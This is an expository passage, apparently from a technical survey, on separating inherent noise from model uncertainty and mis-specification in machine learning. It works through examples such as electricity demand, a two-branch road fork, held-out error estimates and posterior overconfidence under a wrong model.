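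More data of the same kind improve the estimate of the noise but do not lower the noise. In the unknown-mean example the noise variance was 0.25. If the variance is also unknown, the standard error of its usual estimate is 0.12 with ten observations and 0.011 with a thousand. The estimate converges to 0.25 as observations accumulate. Haußmann and colleagues warn against a similar confusion in physics. The error bar on the rate of a random event shrinks as more events are counted, but it measures uncertainty about a parameter, and each event stays as random as before.

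### What "irreducible" depends on

A die's motion follows classical mechanics, so someone who measured its speed, spin and position precisely enough could predict the face. Haußmann and colleagues therefore count a die roll as noise only relative to models that leave out those details. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same argument about a coin toss and concludes that the line between noise and ignorance is clear only within a chosen model.

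A missing sensor is the everyday version. Let $s$ be a quantity that nobody recorded. The law of total variance, with $s$ in the place of the weights, gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x, s) \mid x\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, s] \mid x\big).$$

Suppose $y$ is a town's electricity demand and $x$ is the hour of the day. At six in the evening, demand averages 14 on cold days and 10 on mild ones, the two kinds of day are equally common, and the variance within each kind is 1. Given only the hour, the noise variance at six is $1 + 4 = 5$, where the 4 comes from the difference between cold and mild days. Adding temperature as an input would reduce the noise variance to 1, but another ten years of records without temperatures would leave it at 5.

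Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap along one feature but separate completely once a second feature is added. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty together, likewise recommends measuring more features per case as the practical way to reduce noise. Kendall and Gal write in their article that more data cannot reduce noise, and on their conference poster that greater sensor precision can explain it away. The two statements are compatible because a better sensor changes $x$, whereas more data only add examples with the same kind of $x$.

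An extra input cannot raise the average noise variance, since neither term in the formula is negative, but it can raise the variance in a particular case. For example, if the variance is 11 on the one day in ten that is stormy and 1 on other days, and the mean is the same on all days, the noise variance without a weather report is 2. On a day reported as stormy, it is 11.

A radioactive atom has a one-half chance of decaying within one half-life, and in standard quantum mechanics no further measurement of the atom would tell us whether it will. Haußmann and colleagues use such cases as exceptions to the view that noise is always relative to a model, because physical law makes this randomness irreducible. A forecaster treats this noise the same way in calculations as noise that more measurements could reduce, but looking for another sensor is only worthwhile for the reducible kind.

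Defining inherent noise as irreducible has a second weakness. Model uncertainty can also remain after any amount of training data if the data come from the wrong inputs, as in the earlier model with separate weights for negative and positive inputs. Young (2026) proves this with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Someone tosses a fair coin once and hides the result. All training examples have input 0, where each label is equally likely to be positive or negative, regardless of the hidden coin. At input 1, the label is positive with probability 0.9 if the hidden coin shows heads and 0.1 if it shows tails.

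A forecast at input 1 then has a total entropy of 0.693 nats, of which 0.325 is noise and 0.368 comes from not knowing the hidden coin. Mutual information, as a measure of model uncertainty, includes the 0.368. But model uncertainty is commonly defined as the part that vanishes with more training data, and that definition excludes the 0.368 because training examples at input 0 never reduce it. Ten labels from input 1 would reduce it to about 0.006 or less, by Young's bound. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on how the data are collected.

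Young argues that in practice people call uncertainty reducible when more samples from the training population would reduce it. For example, they validate an uncertainty estimate by checking that it shrinks as the training set grows. One could object that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data in principle, but Young answers that this gives up the definition as stated, because reducibility then depends on which data one is allowed to collect. Even a little training data at input 1 would eventually reduce the 0.368, but if only one example in a thousand comes from there, at least a quarter of it remains after 780 examples.

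Defining noise through the true $p(y \mid x)$ avoids the difficulty. Knowing that distribution at input 1 would remove the 0.368 and leave the 0.325. Inherent noise is the uncertainty that would remain however many input–outcome pairs we collected, at any input, as long as we kept recording the same input variables.

### Noise that a clarified input would remove

With a language model, the user could often supply the missing input. Someone who asks "Who won the race?" has a particular race in mind and could name it. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov et al., 2026) separates the noise that such a clarification would remove from the noise that would remain.

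Let $x$ be the question as typed and $z$ the fully specified question behind it, which they call the intent. They assume that $z$ contains everything in $x$ that bears on the answer, and that clarifying the question does not change the set of possible answers. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the model's forecast. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, the expected loss is

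$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[H[p(y \mid z)]\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid z)\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\big)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,q(y \mid x)\big).$$

The entropy term is the residual noise, which would remain even if the intent were known. The divergence between $p(y \mid z)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ is the **specification uncertainty**, the expected gain from asking what the user meant. The divergence between $p(y \mid x)$ and $q(y \mid x)$ is the model's own error. Residual noise and specification uncertainty add up to $H[p(y \mid x)]$, the ordinary inherent noise, because averaging $p(y \mid z)$ over the possible intents gives $p(y \mid x)$. A similar split holds for every loss that the true distribution minimises.

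Specification uncertainty arises when an input leaves something out. Despite the similar name, it is unrelated to model mis-specification, in which the hypothesis space does not contain the truth. Mis-specification can occur even when every question is clear.

Suppose a traveller asks whether "the train" will be late, and is equally likely to mean either of two trains, one late 90% of the time and the other 10%. The total noise is 0.693 nats. Asking which train the traveller means removes 0.368 nats on average and leaves 0.325. Two equally likely weight settings that forecast 0.9 and 0.1 would give the same numbers, because the formula is the same with weight settings in place of the trains the traveller might mean. But asking the traveller would not reduce uncertainty about the weights, and more training data would not reveal which train this traveller meant.

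To estimate the terms, Vashurin and colleagues let an ensemble answer several clarified versions of each question. Write $q_{z,w}$ for the forecast of the member with weights $w$ on the clarified question $z$, $q_w$ for that member's average over clarifications, and $q$ for the average over members as well. Then

$$H[q] = \mathbb{E}_{z,w}\big[H[q_{z,w}]\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z,w}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_{z,w}\,\|\,q_w)\big] + \mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_w\,\|\,q)\big].$$

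The divergence between $q_w$ and $q$ is the mutual information between outcome and weights. The other two terms sum to the expected entropy, which is the single noise term in the standard split.

Question-answer pairs alone cannot determine how the noise divides. A 50% chance that a train is late could come from one unpredictable train, or from two trains, one always late and the other never late. Dividing the noise therefore requires outside information about what people might mean. For the text experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna wrote five clarifications per question. The method can underestimate specification uncertainty if these clarifications vary less than real intents, and overestimate it if they include implausible readings.

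Vashurin and colleagues tested the scores on AmbigQA, a set of 1,971 questions of which 1,141 have more than one reading. The measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gives 0.5. They used two ensembles of fine-tuned Gemma models and one ensemble of four unrelated models:

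| Score used to detect ambiguity | Gemma E2B | Gemma E4B | Four different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification uncertainty | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Residual noise | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Model uncertainty | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Undivided noise, without clarifications | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Specification uncertainty is the only useful score here, though 0.60 to 0.67 is modest. On CoQAR-U, a second set in which the team deleted the key information from 1,000 passages, it scored 0.77 to 0.79. The undivided noise already scored 0.74 to 0.77 there, so splitting it added little. Splitting the noise helped more with photographs. In distinguishing those with 30% of their area masked from those with 10% masked, specification uncertainty scored 0.66 and 0.69 on two datasets, and no other score exceeded 0.58.

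The undivided noise predicted which answers would be wrong better than the residual noise did in all six combinations of ensemble and text dataset. With the smaller Gemma models on the clear AmbigQA questions, for instance, the AUROC was 0.84 for the undivided noise and 0.81 for the residual noise. Splitting the noise is more useful for deciding whether to ask a clarifying question than for deciding whether to trust an answer.

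Vashurin and colleagues also disagree with two earlier methods based on clarifications, which treat the uncertainty left after clarifying as model uncertainty. They object that a perfect forecaster would still have this uncertainty whenever the answer is random given the intent. Calling it model uncertainty would wrongly suggest that such a forecaster could be improved.

### Estimating noise with a variance output

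Nix and Weigend proposed in 1994 that a network should output a variance $\hat\sigma^2(x)$ alongside its forecast $\hat y(x)$. Kendall and Gal brought the idea into Bayesian deep learning in 2017. Training minimises the negative logarithm of a normal likelihood, which for one example is, up to a constant,

$$L = \frac{(y - \hat y(x))^2}{2\hat\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\ln \hat\sigma^2(x).$$

The network can learn the noise variance without noise labels because the loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the squared error. For a squared error of 4, a variance of 1 gives a loss of 2, a variance of 4 gives 1.19, and a variance of 16 gives 1.51. Over many similar inputs, the best variance is their average squared error. Kendall and Gal had the network output $\ln\hat\sigma^2$ instead of the variance itself, which keeps the variance positive and avoids division by zero.

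Dividing by $\hat\sigma^2$ also reduces the influence of noisy examples on the forecast. Kendall and Gal saw this as an advantage, since wrong labels then do less damage, and they reported gains of 1% to 3% over non-Bayesian networks from modelling noise this way. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed how the same division can ruin the fit. The gradient of the loss with respect to the forecast is

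$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat y} = \frac{\hat y - y}{\hat\sigma^2}.$$

If the variance has adapted to the squared error, the gradient has size $1/|\hat y - y|$. An example with an error of 0.1 then has a gradient ten times as large as an example with an error of 1. Regions that the network fits badly at first get a high variance, so they have less and less influence on training, and the poor fit persists as apparent noise.

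One demonstration used a sine wave with very little noise (a standard deviation of 0.01 on an amplitude of 0.4). Training on squared error reached the best fit after 100,000 updates. With the normal likelihood, the network still fit part of the wave badly after ten million updates, and it predicted a large noise variance there. In a dataset of sliding objects, the examples that training ignored were the most important, because they recorded the physical interactions.

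As a remedy, Seitzer and colleagues multiply each example's loss by $\hat\sigma^{2\beta}$, which they treat as a constant when computing gradients. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the original loss, and $\beta = 1$ trains the forecast exactly as squared error would. They found that $\beta = 0.5$ was generally the best compromise. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* proposes, as a standard for all such remedies, that adding a variance output should not increase a network's squared error.

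In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) think the main problem is instead that a large modern network can fit its training data perfectly, noise included. The training errors then go to zero, and the loss falls without limit as the predicted variance shrinks, so the network predicts almost no noise. They found that the predicted variances often still ranked the inputs correctly and only had the wrong scale. Multiplying them all by one factor, fitted on held-out data, was enough to make the older methods work well.

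They did not generally see the poor forecasts that Seitzer and colleagues described, provided training continued until the forecasts stopped improving. They suspect that earlier researchers often stopped training too soon because they monitored the likelihood instead of the forecast error. Stopping too soon cannot explain the sine wave example, where the forecasts were still wrong after ten million updates, so the severity of the problem probably depends on the data and the network.

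Their own method trains the forecast first, freezes it, and then fits the variance on held-out data as a simple function of the network's intermediate layers. Using only 200 held-out examples, about 0.2% of the training set's size, it beat jointly trained networks on one molecular property, but the $\beta$-weighted loss did better on a dataset of California house prices.

Even a well-trained variance output can describe the noise badly if the noise is not bell-shaped, because variance measures only spread. *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car approaching a fork, where human drivers steer either left or right. A normal distribution with a free variance can match the mean and variance of their steering exactly, but its most probable action is to drive straight on between the lanes.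 Cervera and colleagues describe the noise properly with normalising flows, networks that reshape a simple distribution into almost any other.

*JUCAL* raises the related problem of a model too simple for the relation between input and outcome. For example, an ensemble of straight lines fitted to a strongly curved relation counts the misfit as noise. *JUCAL* treats this as a minor problem because a large enough network can approximate any reasonable function. A larger network can correct the mean, but it cannot reproduce the fork, because a normal likelihood has only one peak whatever the network's size.

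### Estimating noise from held-out errors

The simplest estimate needs no variance output. Zhu and Laptev, who used it for Uber's trip forecasts, set aside $V$ examples that played no part in training and average the squared errors on them:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\big(y_v - \hat f(x_v)\big)^2.$$

This gives one figure for all inputs, so it estimates the average noise variance if the noise varies.

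What the figure contains besides noise becomes clear if we imagine repeating the training with many different training sets $D$. Let $\hat f_D(x)$ be the forecast from one of them, $\bar f(x)$ the average of these forecasts over all training sets, and $m_0(x)$ the true mean outcome. The error on a held-out example is then

$$y - \hat f_D(x) = \big(y - m_0(x)\big) + \big(m_0(x) - \bar f(x)\big) + \big(\bar f(x) - \hat f_D(x)\big).$$

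Squaring this gives three squares and three cross terms, and the cross terms vanish on average. The deviation $y - m_0(x)$ averages zero at each input and is independent of the training data, because the example was held out. The deviation $\bar f(x) - \hat f_D(x)$ averages zero over training sets, and $m_0(x) - \bar f(x)$ is a fixed number at each input. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x[\sigma^2(x)]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_D(\hat f_D(x))\big]}_{\text{estimation variance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[(\bar f(x) - m_0(x))^2\big]}_{\text{squared bias}}.$$

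On training examples the independence fails. The network has partly fitted their noise, so their errors are too small.

Zhu and Laptev assume that the fitted network is unbiased, which removes the squared bias and leaves only noise and estimation variance. The estimation variance goes to zero as the training set grows. They conclude that the noise estimate converges to the true level and is slightly too high before that, which makes it conservative.

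With unlimited data, a network trained on squared error approaches the best-in-class model, the member of its hypothesis space with the lowest expected loss. If the hypothesis space contains the true mean function $m_0$, the bias goes to zero as well. Otherwise $\bar f$ converges to a different function, and more data of the same kind cannot change the squared distance between that function and $m_0$.

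Suppose the true relation is $y = x^2$ plus noise with a variance of 0.01, the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model is a straight line. The best line is flat, at a height of $1/3$. Its average squared bias is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x^2 - \tfrac13)^2\big] = \tfrac15 - \tfrac19 = 0.089.$$

| Training examples | Noise | Estimation variance (approx.) | Squared bias | Expected estimate |
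|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.089 | 0.101 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.00002 | 0.089 | 0.099 |
| Unlimited | 0.01 | 0 | 0.089 | 0.099 |

The estimate converges to about ten times the true noise variance. It is still conservative on average, but not at every input. The 95% interval extends 0.62 on either side of the line, but at $x = 1$ the true mean is 0.67 above the line, so only about 31% of outcomes there fall inside the interval.

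A variance output includes the squared bias as well as the noise. If the forecast is held at the same flat line, the output that minimises the loss is $\sigma^2(x) + (\bar f(x) - m_0(x))^2$, or $0.01 + 0.44 = 0.45$ at $x = 1$. The interval is now wide where the forecast is far off, but a reader who mistakes 0.45 for inherent noise would conclude that it can't be reduced, when a curved model would remove almost all of it.

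Repeated outcomes at exactly the same input would make it possible to estimate the noise variance without relying on a model, because it equals half the average squared difference between two such outcomes. Laboratories can often arrange such repeats, but photographs and demand histories almost never repeat exactly.

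## What it means for a model to be mis-specified

A straight line fitted to $y = x^2$ has an average squared bias of 0.089 no matter how many examples it is fitted to, because a straight line cannot match a parabola. The general definition of mis-specification covers the whole distribution of outcomes, not just the mean. A model is correctly specified if some weights $w_0$ give $p(y \mid x, w_0) = p^*(y \mid x)$ throughout the training population, where $p^*(y \mid x)$ is the true distribution, and mis-specified if no weights do. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) defines the term this way for statistical models in general and leaves open whether the model or the data are at fault. For instance, an outlier may be a recording error or a sign that the model omits something real.

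If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, the expected loss of any weights $w$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p(y \mid x, w)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[H[p^*(y \mid x)]\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x, w)\big)\big].$$

The entropy does not depend on $w$, so the best-in-class model is the one with the smallest average divergence from the truth. That smallest divergence is the gap, which is zero for a correctly specified model.

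Training data help choose among the members of $\mathcal{H}$ but do not add new ones. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, show that under standard conditions the maximum-likelihood fit converges to the best-in-class model whether or not $\mathcal{H}$ contains the truth. Jewson contrasts the effect of a wrong likelihood, which generally remains as data accumulate, with that of a badly chosen prior, which fades.

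A small gap can still matter. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (Kato, Tax and Loog, 2022) gives the example of a model that assumes normal noise when the true noise has heavier tails. Suppose that noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one. The best normal fit has the same mean and variance, and the gap is only 0.072 nats. Its 95% interval contains 93.7% of outcomes, a shortfall that few users would notice. But 0.35% of outcomes lie more than four standard deviations from the mean, about 55 times as many as the normal distribution predicts. A monitoring system with its threshold at four standard deviations would therefore raise far too many alarms.

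Closing the gap requires a different model, such as one with a Laplace likelihood here or a squared term for the parabola. Kato and colleagues warn that a new hypothesis space can lie further from the truth than the old one. A new space that contains the old one avoids this risk, but finding the best model in a larger space takes more data.

### How a network comes to be wrong

The model in the Laplace example assumes the wrong form of noise, as does a model with constant variance when the true noise varies. Ordinary squared-error training also treats the errors in different outputs as unrelated, which is a poor assumption for the joints of a robot arm.

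A missing input can make the assumed form of the noise wrong. In the electricity example, demand at six in the evening averaged 14 on cold days and 10 on mild ones, with a variance of 1 within each kind of day. Suppose demand is normally distributed within each kind of day. If nobody records the temperature, the true distribution at six has two peaks, which a normal likelihood cannot express. The best normal fit has a mean of 12 and a variance of 5, and its density at 12 is more than three times the true density. Adding temperature as an input would correct the mis-specification, as would using a likelihood with two peaks. The extra variance from the missing temperature is inherent noise relative to the hour alone, but Gruber and colleagues would count it as epistemic relative to a model that includes temperature.

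A network with too little capacity is mis-specified in the same way as a straight line fitted to curved data, because its mean prediction cannot curve enough to follow the true mean. Adding hidden units usually fixes this.

Dependent data are a different kind of fault, because every distribution $p(y \mid x, w_0)$ may be right. The mistake is to multiply the likelihoods of the examples together as if each were new evidence. In the unknown-mean example, the prior variance is 1 and each observation adds 4 to the precision. If a faulty logger saves each of ten observations ten times, a model that treats the hundred rows as independent gives a posterior variance of $1/401 = 0.0025$, when the correct figure is $1/41 = 0.024$. With a longer recording, the model's variance stays about ten times too small, but both figures shrink towards zero, so the forecast still converges to the right value, unlike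 with the other faults. Real dependence is usually subtler. Gruber and colleagues describe image sets in which each annotator labels many images and brings the same habits to all of them.

Labels can also be wrong. Suppose a patient with certain symptoms has a disease with probability 0.9, and annotators swap the label 10% of the time, whether or not the patient has the disease. The probability that the patient is labeled as having the disease is then $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. A flexible network can learn 0.82 exactly, but it would then underestimate the probability of disease even though it models the labels correctly. More labels of the same quality would not fix this. When both kinds of labeling error are equally likely, they cancel only where the true probability is 0.5.

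### Whether a flexible network can be mis-specified

Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that neural networks make such weak assumptions that uncertainty about the hypothesis space "essentially disappears". This argument relies on the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired.

The argument works well for classification, where the unknown is the list of class probabilities at each input. This list is a function of the input, and the softmax can output any such list to within a tiny error. For a numerical outcome, the theorem covers how the mean and variance change with the input, but not the form of the noise, which the network's builder chose in advance. Cervera and colleagues therefore describe this limitation as independent of how expressive the network is.

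The theorem also guarantees only that suitable weights exist. Kato and colleagues note that training may not find them, and that the network may need exponentially many hidden units. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) add in *DEUP* that the prior, limited computation, early stopping and the tendencies of stochastic gradient descent all restrict which weights a network reaches in practice. They count the resulting bias as mis-specification. Under the definition above, it is a training failure because the truth is in $\mathcal{H}$, though it can make forecasts just as wrong as mis-specification does.

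Gruber and colleagues object that the argument assumes every relevant input is available and measured without error. The objection is strong if the aim is to learn the relation that a complete set of inputs would reveal, but weaker if the aim is only to predict from the recorded inputs, because a sufficiently flexible model could learn $p^*(y \mid x)$ for those inputs, including its humps. Few regression networks are that flexible, since most use a normal likelihood.

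### The road fork

When a car approaches a fork, human drivers steer either left or right, so a model can predict the mean correctly and still have the wrong form of noise. Cervera and colleagues built an artificial version of this problem in which they knew the true distribution. For inputs between −4 and 4, the outcome is $x^3 - 50$ or $x^3 + 50$ with equal probability, plus normal noise with a variance of 9. They compared three noise models, which were a normal distribution with a fixed variance, a normal distribution whose variance the network predicts, and a normalising flow, which can take almost any shape.

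The true mean is $x^3$, and the true variance is $9 + 50^2 = 2509$. The best normal fit has that mean and variance, but its most probable outcome, $x^3$, almost never occurs. At the centre of either branch, its density is 0.0048, while the true density is 0.066. Its expected loss is 5.33 nats, which is 2.12 nats more than the entropy of the true distribution, 3.21 nats.

The team also tested an easier problem with one branch, $y = x^3$ plus noise, and a real-world one, predicting steering angles from front-camera images in the Udacity self-driving car challenge. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood on test data, where lower is better. It can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.

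| Noise model | Two branches, 50 training examples | One branch, 20 training examples | Real steering angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, fixed variance | 144.46 | 2.70 | −2.00 |
| Normal, variance output | 5.40 | 3.36 | −2.76 |
| Normalising flow | 3.82 | 3.43 | −2.91 |

The loss of 144.46 comes from fixing the variance at 9, the noise within a single branch, which puts outcomes about 17 standard deviations from the forecast. Fixing the variance at 2509 would lower the best possible loss to 5.33, because the true variance is the same at every input. With 50 examples, the network with a variance output is already within 0.07 of that limit, so more data could hardly improve it. The flow's loss is limited only by the entropy of 3.21.

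On the one-branch problem, the simplest model did best. All three models can represent the true distribution there, but the flexible ones have more to learn from the 20 examples. On the real roads, the model with a variance output clearly beat the one with a fixed variance. The flow did better still by 0.15, but this is weak evidence for the flow because the lead is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.13. The lead may be small because forks are rare in the recordings. Cervera and colleagues note that the recordings cover only a short period of driving, so the examples are not independent.

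They then used mean-field variational inference and 1,000 two-branch examples to give the fixed-variance network a distribution over its weights. Within the training range, the model uncertainty almost vanished, as it should have. Model uncertainty measures doubt about which weights are best, and the data had established that the best mean is $x^3$. For scale, a thousand observations at a single input, with an assumed noise variance of 9 and a broad prior, would leave the mean with a standard deviation of 0.09, while the outcomes lie about 50 away from it.

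Averaging over weights did not correct the noise model either. With 50 examples, it changed the fixed-variance model's loss from 144.46 to 144.86 and the variance-output model's loss from 5.40 to 5.41. The flow's loss went from 3.82 to 3.75, a change well within its error.

A car that returns control to its driver only when model uncertainty is high would therefore keep control at the fork and steer between the lanes. A network that also outputs a variance would at least predict a large noise variance there, although each lane on its own is easy to follow. A flow would predict one lane or the other, and a navigation system could choose between them.

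### Two meanings of one word

Zhu and Laptev use "misspecification" for a change of population because their variance formula assumes that one process generates both the training and the test data, and anomaly detection looks for cases where that assumption is false. In the statistical sense, a model is mis-specified when it cannot express the single population that the data come from. The two meanings are easy to confuse; Kato and colleagues, for instance, list Malinin and Gales's "distributional uncertainty" as a name for mis-specification, although Malinin and Gales meant a mismatch between training and test data.

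The two-branch problem is an example of mis-specification without distribution shift. The training and test data come from the same process over the same range of inputs, and the normal models are wrong across that whole range.

The test inputs can differ from the training inputs without the model being mis-specified. Suppose the truth is a straight line through the origin, $y = wx$, with normal noise of variance 0.25, and the model has exactly this form. All the training inputs are at 1 and all the test inputs are at 10. With $n$ training examples and a broad prior, the posterior variance of $w$ is $0.25/n$, so the model uncertainty at the test inputs is $10^2 \times 0.25/n = 25/n$. This is a hundred times larger than at the training inputs, but it still goes to zero as $n$ grows.

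Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general form of this result. For a broad class of correctly specified models under covariate shift, the excess loss of an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit is at most proportional, up to a logarithmic factor, to

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(I_T\, I_S^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

where $I_S$ and $I_T$ are the Fisher information matrices of the training and test populations. In the straight-line example these are 4 and 400, which gives the factor of 100. No method can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor, even though the fit uses no test data at all. The proof requires a correctly specified model. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) credits Shimodaira with the original contrast, in 2000: a straight line fitted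 to a quadratic relation needs a correction for covariate shift, and a model that contains the truth does not.

Conditional shift is a more serious problem. If the slope changes from 2 to 3 after training, the model can represent both lines, but more data from before the change only narrows its posterior around a slope of 2. At an input of 10, the prediction is then off by 10, with almost no model uncertainty.

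The two problems also need different checks. Held-out examples from the training population can reveal a wrong noise form, for example through poor coverage, but they cannot show that the next batch of data will come from a different population.

### Four gaps between a network and the truth

Haußmann and colleagues place both meanings in a taxonomy with four parts. It uses five distributions. The truth in the training population is $p^*$, and the truth in the test population is $\tilde p$. The best-in-class model is $\hat p$, and $\hat p_N$ is the ideal fit to $N$ training examples. What training actually produces is $\hat p_{N,\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ stands for the random start, the order of the examples and other accidents of training. With $d$ as any measure of the difference between two distributions, the gaps are:

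| Gap | Measure | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Training variability | $\mathbb{E}_\alpha[d(\hat p_{N,\alpha}, \hat p_N)]$ | Better optimisation, a more stable training objective, ensembles |
| Data variability | $\mathbb{E}_D[d(\hat p_N, \hat p)]$ | More data, especially informative data |
| Model bias | $d(p^*, \hat p)$ | A larger hypothesis space, better built-in assumptions, a revised model |
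| Domain shift | $d(p^*, \tilde p)$ | Data from the new domain, recalibration, knowledge of the domain |

Training variability and data variability together correspond to model uncertainty, and model bias is mis-specification. Inherent noise is not in the table because it is the spread of $p^*$ itself. Haußmann and colleagues call all four gaps epistemic, but they class model bias and domain shift as systematic because neither disappears with more data from the original population.

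In the two-branch results, the variance-output model had a test loss of 5.40 nats, of which 3.21 is inherent noise and 2.12 is model bias. There is no domain shift, so the remaining loss of about 0.07 comes from training and data variability combined, which is the only part that a Bayesian treatment of the weights addresses.

The calculation is possible only because the truth is known. Haußmann and colleagues also warn that the gaps are not strictly separable in practice, since changing the dataset can make training more or less stable. The measure of domain shift is also limited because it compares only the relation between input and outcome in the two populations. Under pure covariate shift it is therefore zero, even if every test input lies far from the training data. In the straight-line example, the hundredfold increase in uncertainty would have to appear as data variability, measured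 at the test inputs.

### Whether mis-specification counts as epistemic

Kato and colleagues distinguish three views of how mis-specification relates to epistemic uncertainty. On one view, the hypothesis space is large enough to contain the truth, so mis-specification adds nothing to epistemic uncertainty, which is just the difference between the current fit and the fit that unlimited data would give. This view is based on universal approximation and is reasonable for a large classifier.

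Kato and colleagues find that the most common approach in the literature measures epistemic uncertainty as if the model were correct, even when it is wrong. Usually this is an oversight, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman defend the approach. They argue that expressing doubt about the hypothesis space would require weighing many candidate spaces against each other, which they consider infeasible, and that data support no useful conclusion without some assumptions. Kato and colleagues reply that the resulting estimate can be trusted only if the model is correct, and that the total uncertainty may be far too small.

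On the remaining view, mis-specification is part of epistemic uncertainty. Lahlou and colleagues defend this view by arguing that epistemic uncertainty means lack of knowledge, and that a poor choice of hypothesis space is a lack of knowledge that a better choice would reduce. They propose measuring epistemic uncertainty by the excess risk, which is the expected loss of a forecast minus the lowest expected loss any forecast could achieve at the same input. For squared error this is $(f(x) - m_0(x))^2$, where $f(x)$ is the forecast and $m_0(x)$ is the true mean.

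Their argument is strongest when a system chooses its own training data. In one example, they fitted a Gaussian process to points at both ends of an interval, and in the middle the true function fell outside the uncertainty band. After they added five more points, the predicted standard deviation was almost zero everywhere. A system that collects data where the standard deviation is high would have had no reason to return to the middle.

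These disagreements make published figures hard to compare, as Kato and colleagues complain, because figures labelled "epistemic uncertainty" can measure different things. Adopting the excess risk as the common measure would not by itself make them comparable, since its size depends on the loss. For the best normal model of the two-branch problem, the excess risk is 2.12 nats under the logarithmic loss. Under squared error it is zero because the model's mean is exactly right, even though a car that follows the mean drives between the lanes.

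## Why more data can make a wrong model more confident

Bayes' rule compares settings of the weights only with one another. An observation raises the probability of the settings that predicted it better than their rivals did, even if all of them predicted it badly. If $\hat w$ denotes the best-in-class weights and $w$ a rival, each observation changes the log odds of $\hat w$ against $w$ by an average of

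$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*\,\|\,p_w\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*\,\|\,p_{\hat w}\big),$$

which is positive for every worse rival. Only the difference between the two divergences matters, so the odds can grow just as fast when $\hat w$ is far from the truth as when it is close.

Under regularity conditions, the posterior of a mis-specified model converges to the best-in-class model as the data grow, leaving no probability for any other model. *Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) cites a 2012 theorem by Kleijn and van der Vaart for this general result. Variational approximations converge in the same way.

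### One normal for two clusters

Suppose that half of all outcomes come from a normal distribution at −2 and half from a normal distribution at +2, both with variance 1. The model is a single normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean $\mu$, and the prior on $\mu$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The true variance of an outcome is 5, of which 1 comes from the spread within each cluster and 4 from the distance between them. The expected loss of a given $\mu$ is

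$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln p(y \mid \mu)] = \tfrac12\ln 2\pi + \tfrac12\,(5+\mu^2).$$

The best-in-class model is therefore $\mu = 0$, with a loss of 3.42 nats. The true distribution has an entropy of 2.05 nats, so even the best model's loss is 1.37 nats above the minimum possible.

As in the unknown-mean example, each outcome adds a fixed amount to the precision, here 1, so the posterior variance after $n$ outcomes is $1/(1+n)$. The values of the outcomes affect only the centre of the posterior. A hundred outcomes close to 0 therefore give the same posterior width as a hundred split between −2 and +2.

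| Observations | Model uncertainty | Predictive variance | Coverage of a 95% interval centred on 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 1.01 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1.0001 | 48% |

The forecast's expected loss is lowest before any data arrive, at 2.52 nats, and rises to 3.42 nats with a hundred observations. The prior spread happens to make up for part of the missing variance, and the data remove that spread.

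A model that also learned its variance would do better. The best normal distribution has a variance of 5 and a loss of 2.22 nats, and its 95% interval contains 99% of outcomes. But the posterior would still converge to a single bell curve that peaks between the clusters, much like the normal models in the road-fork study.

### Too narrow even for the best mean

The posterior also understates the uncertainty about which $\mu$ is best. Its centre is almost exactly the average outcome, and each outcome has a variance of 5, so the centre has a variance of about $5/n$ across datasets, while the posterior variance is only about $1/n$. With a hundred observations, these variances are 0.05 and 0.01, and a 95% posterior interval for $\mu$ contains the best value, 0, in only about 62% of datasets.

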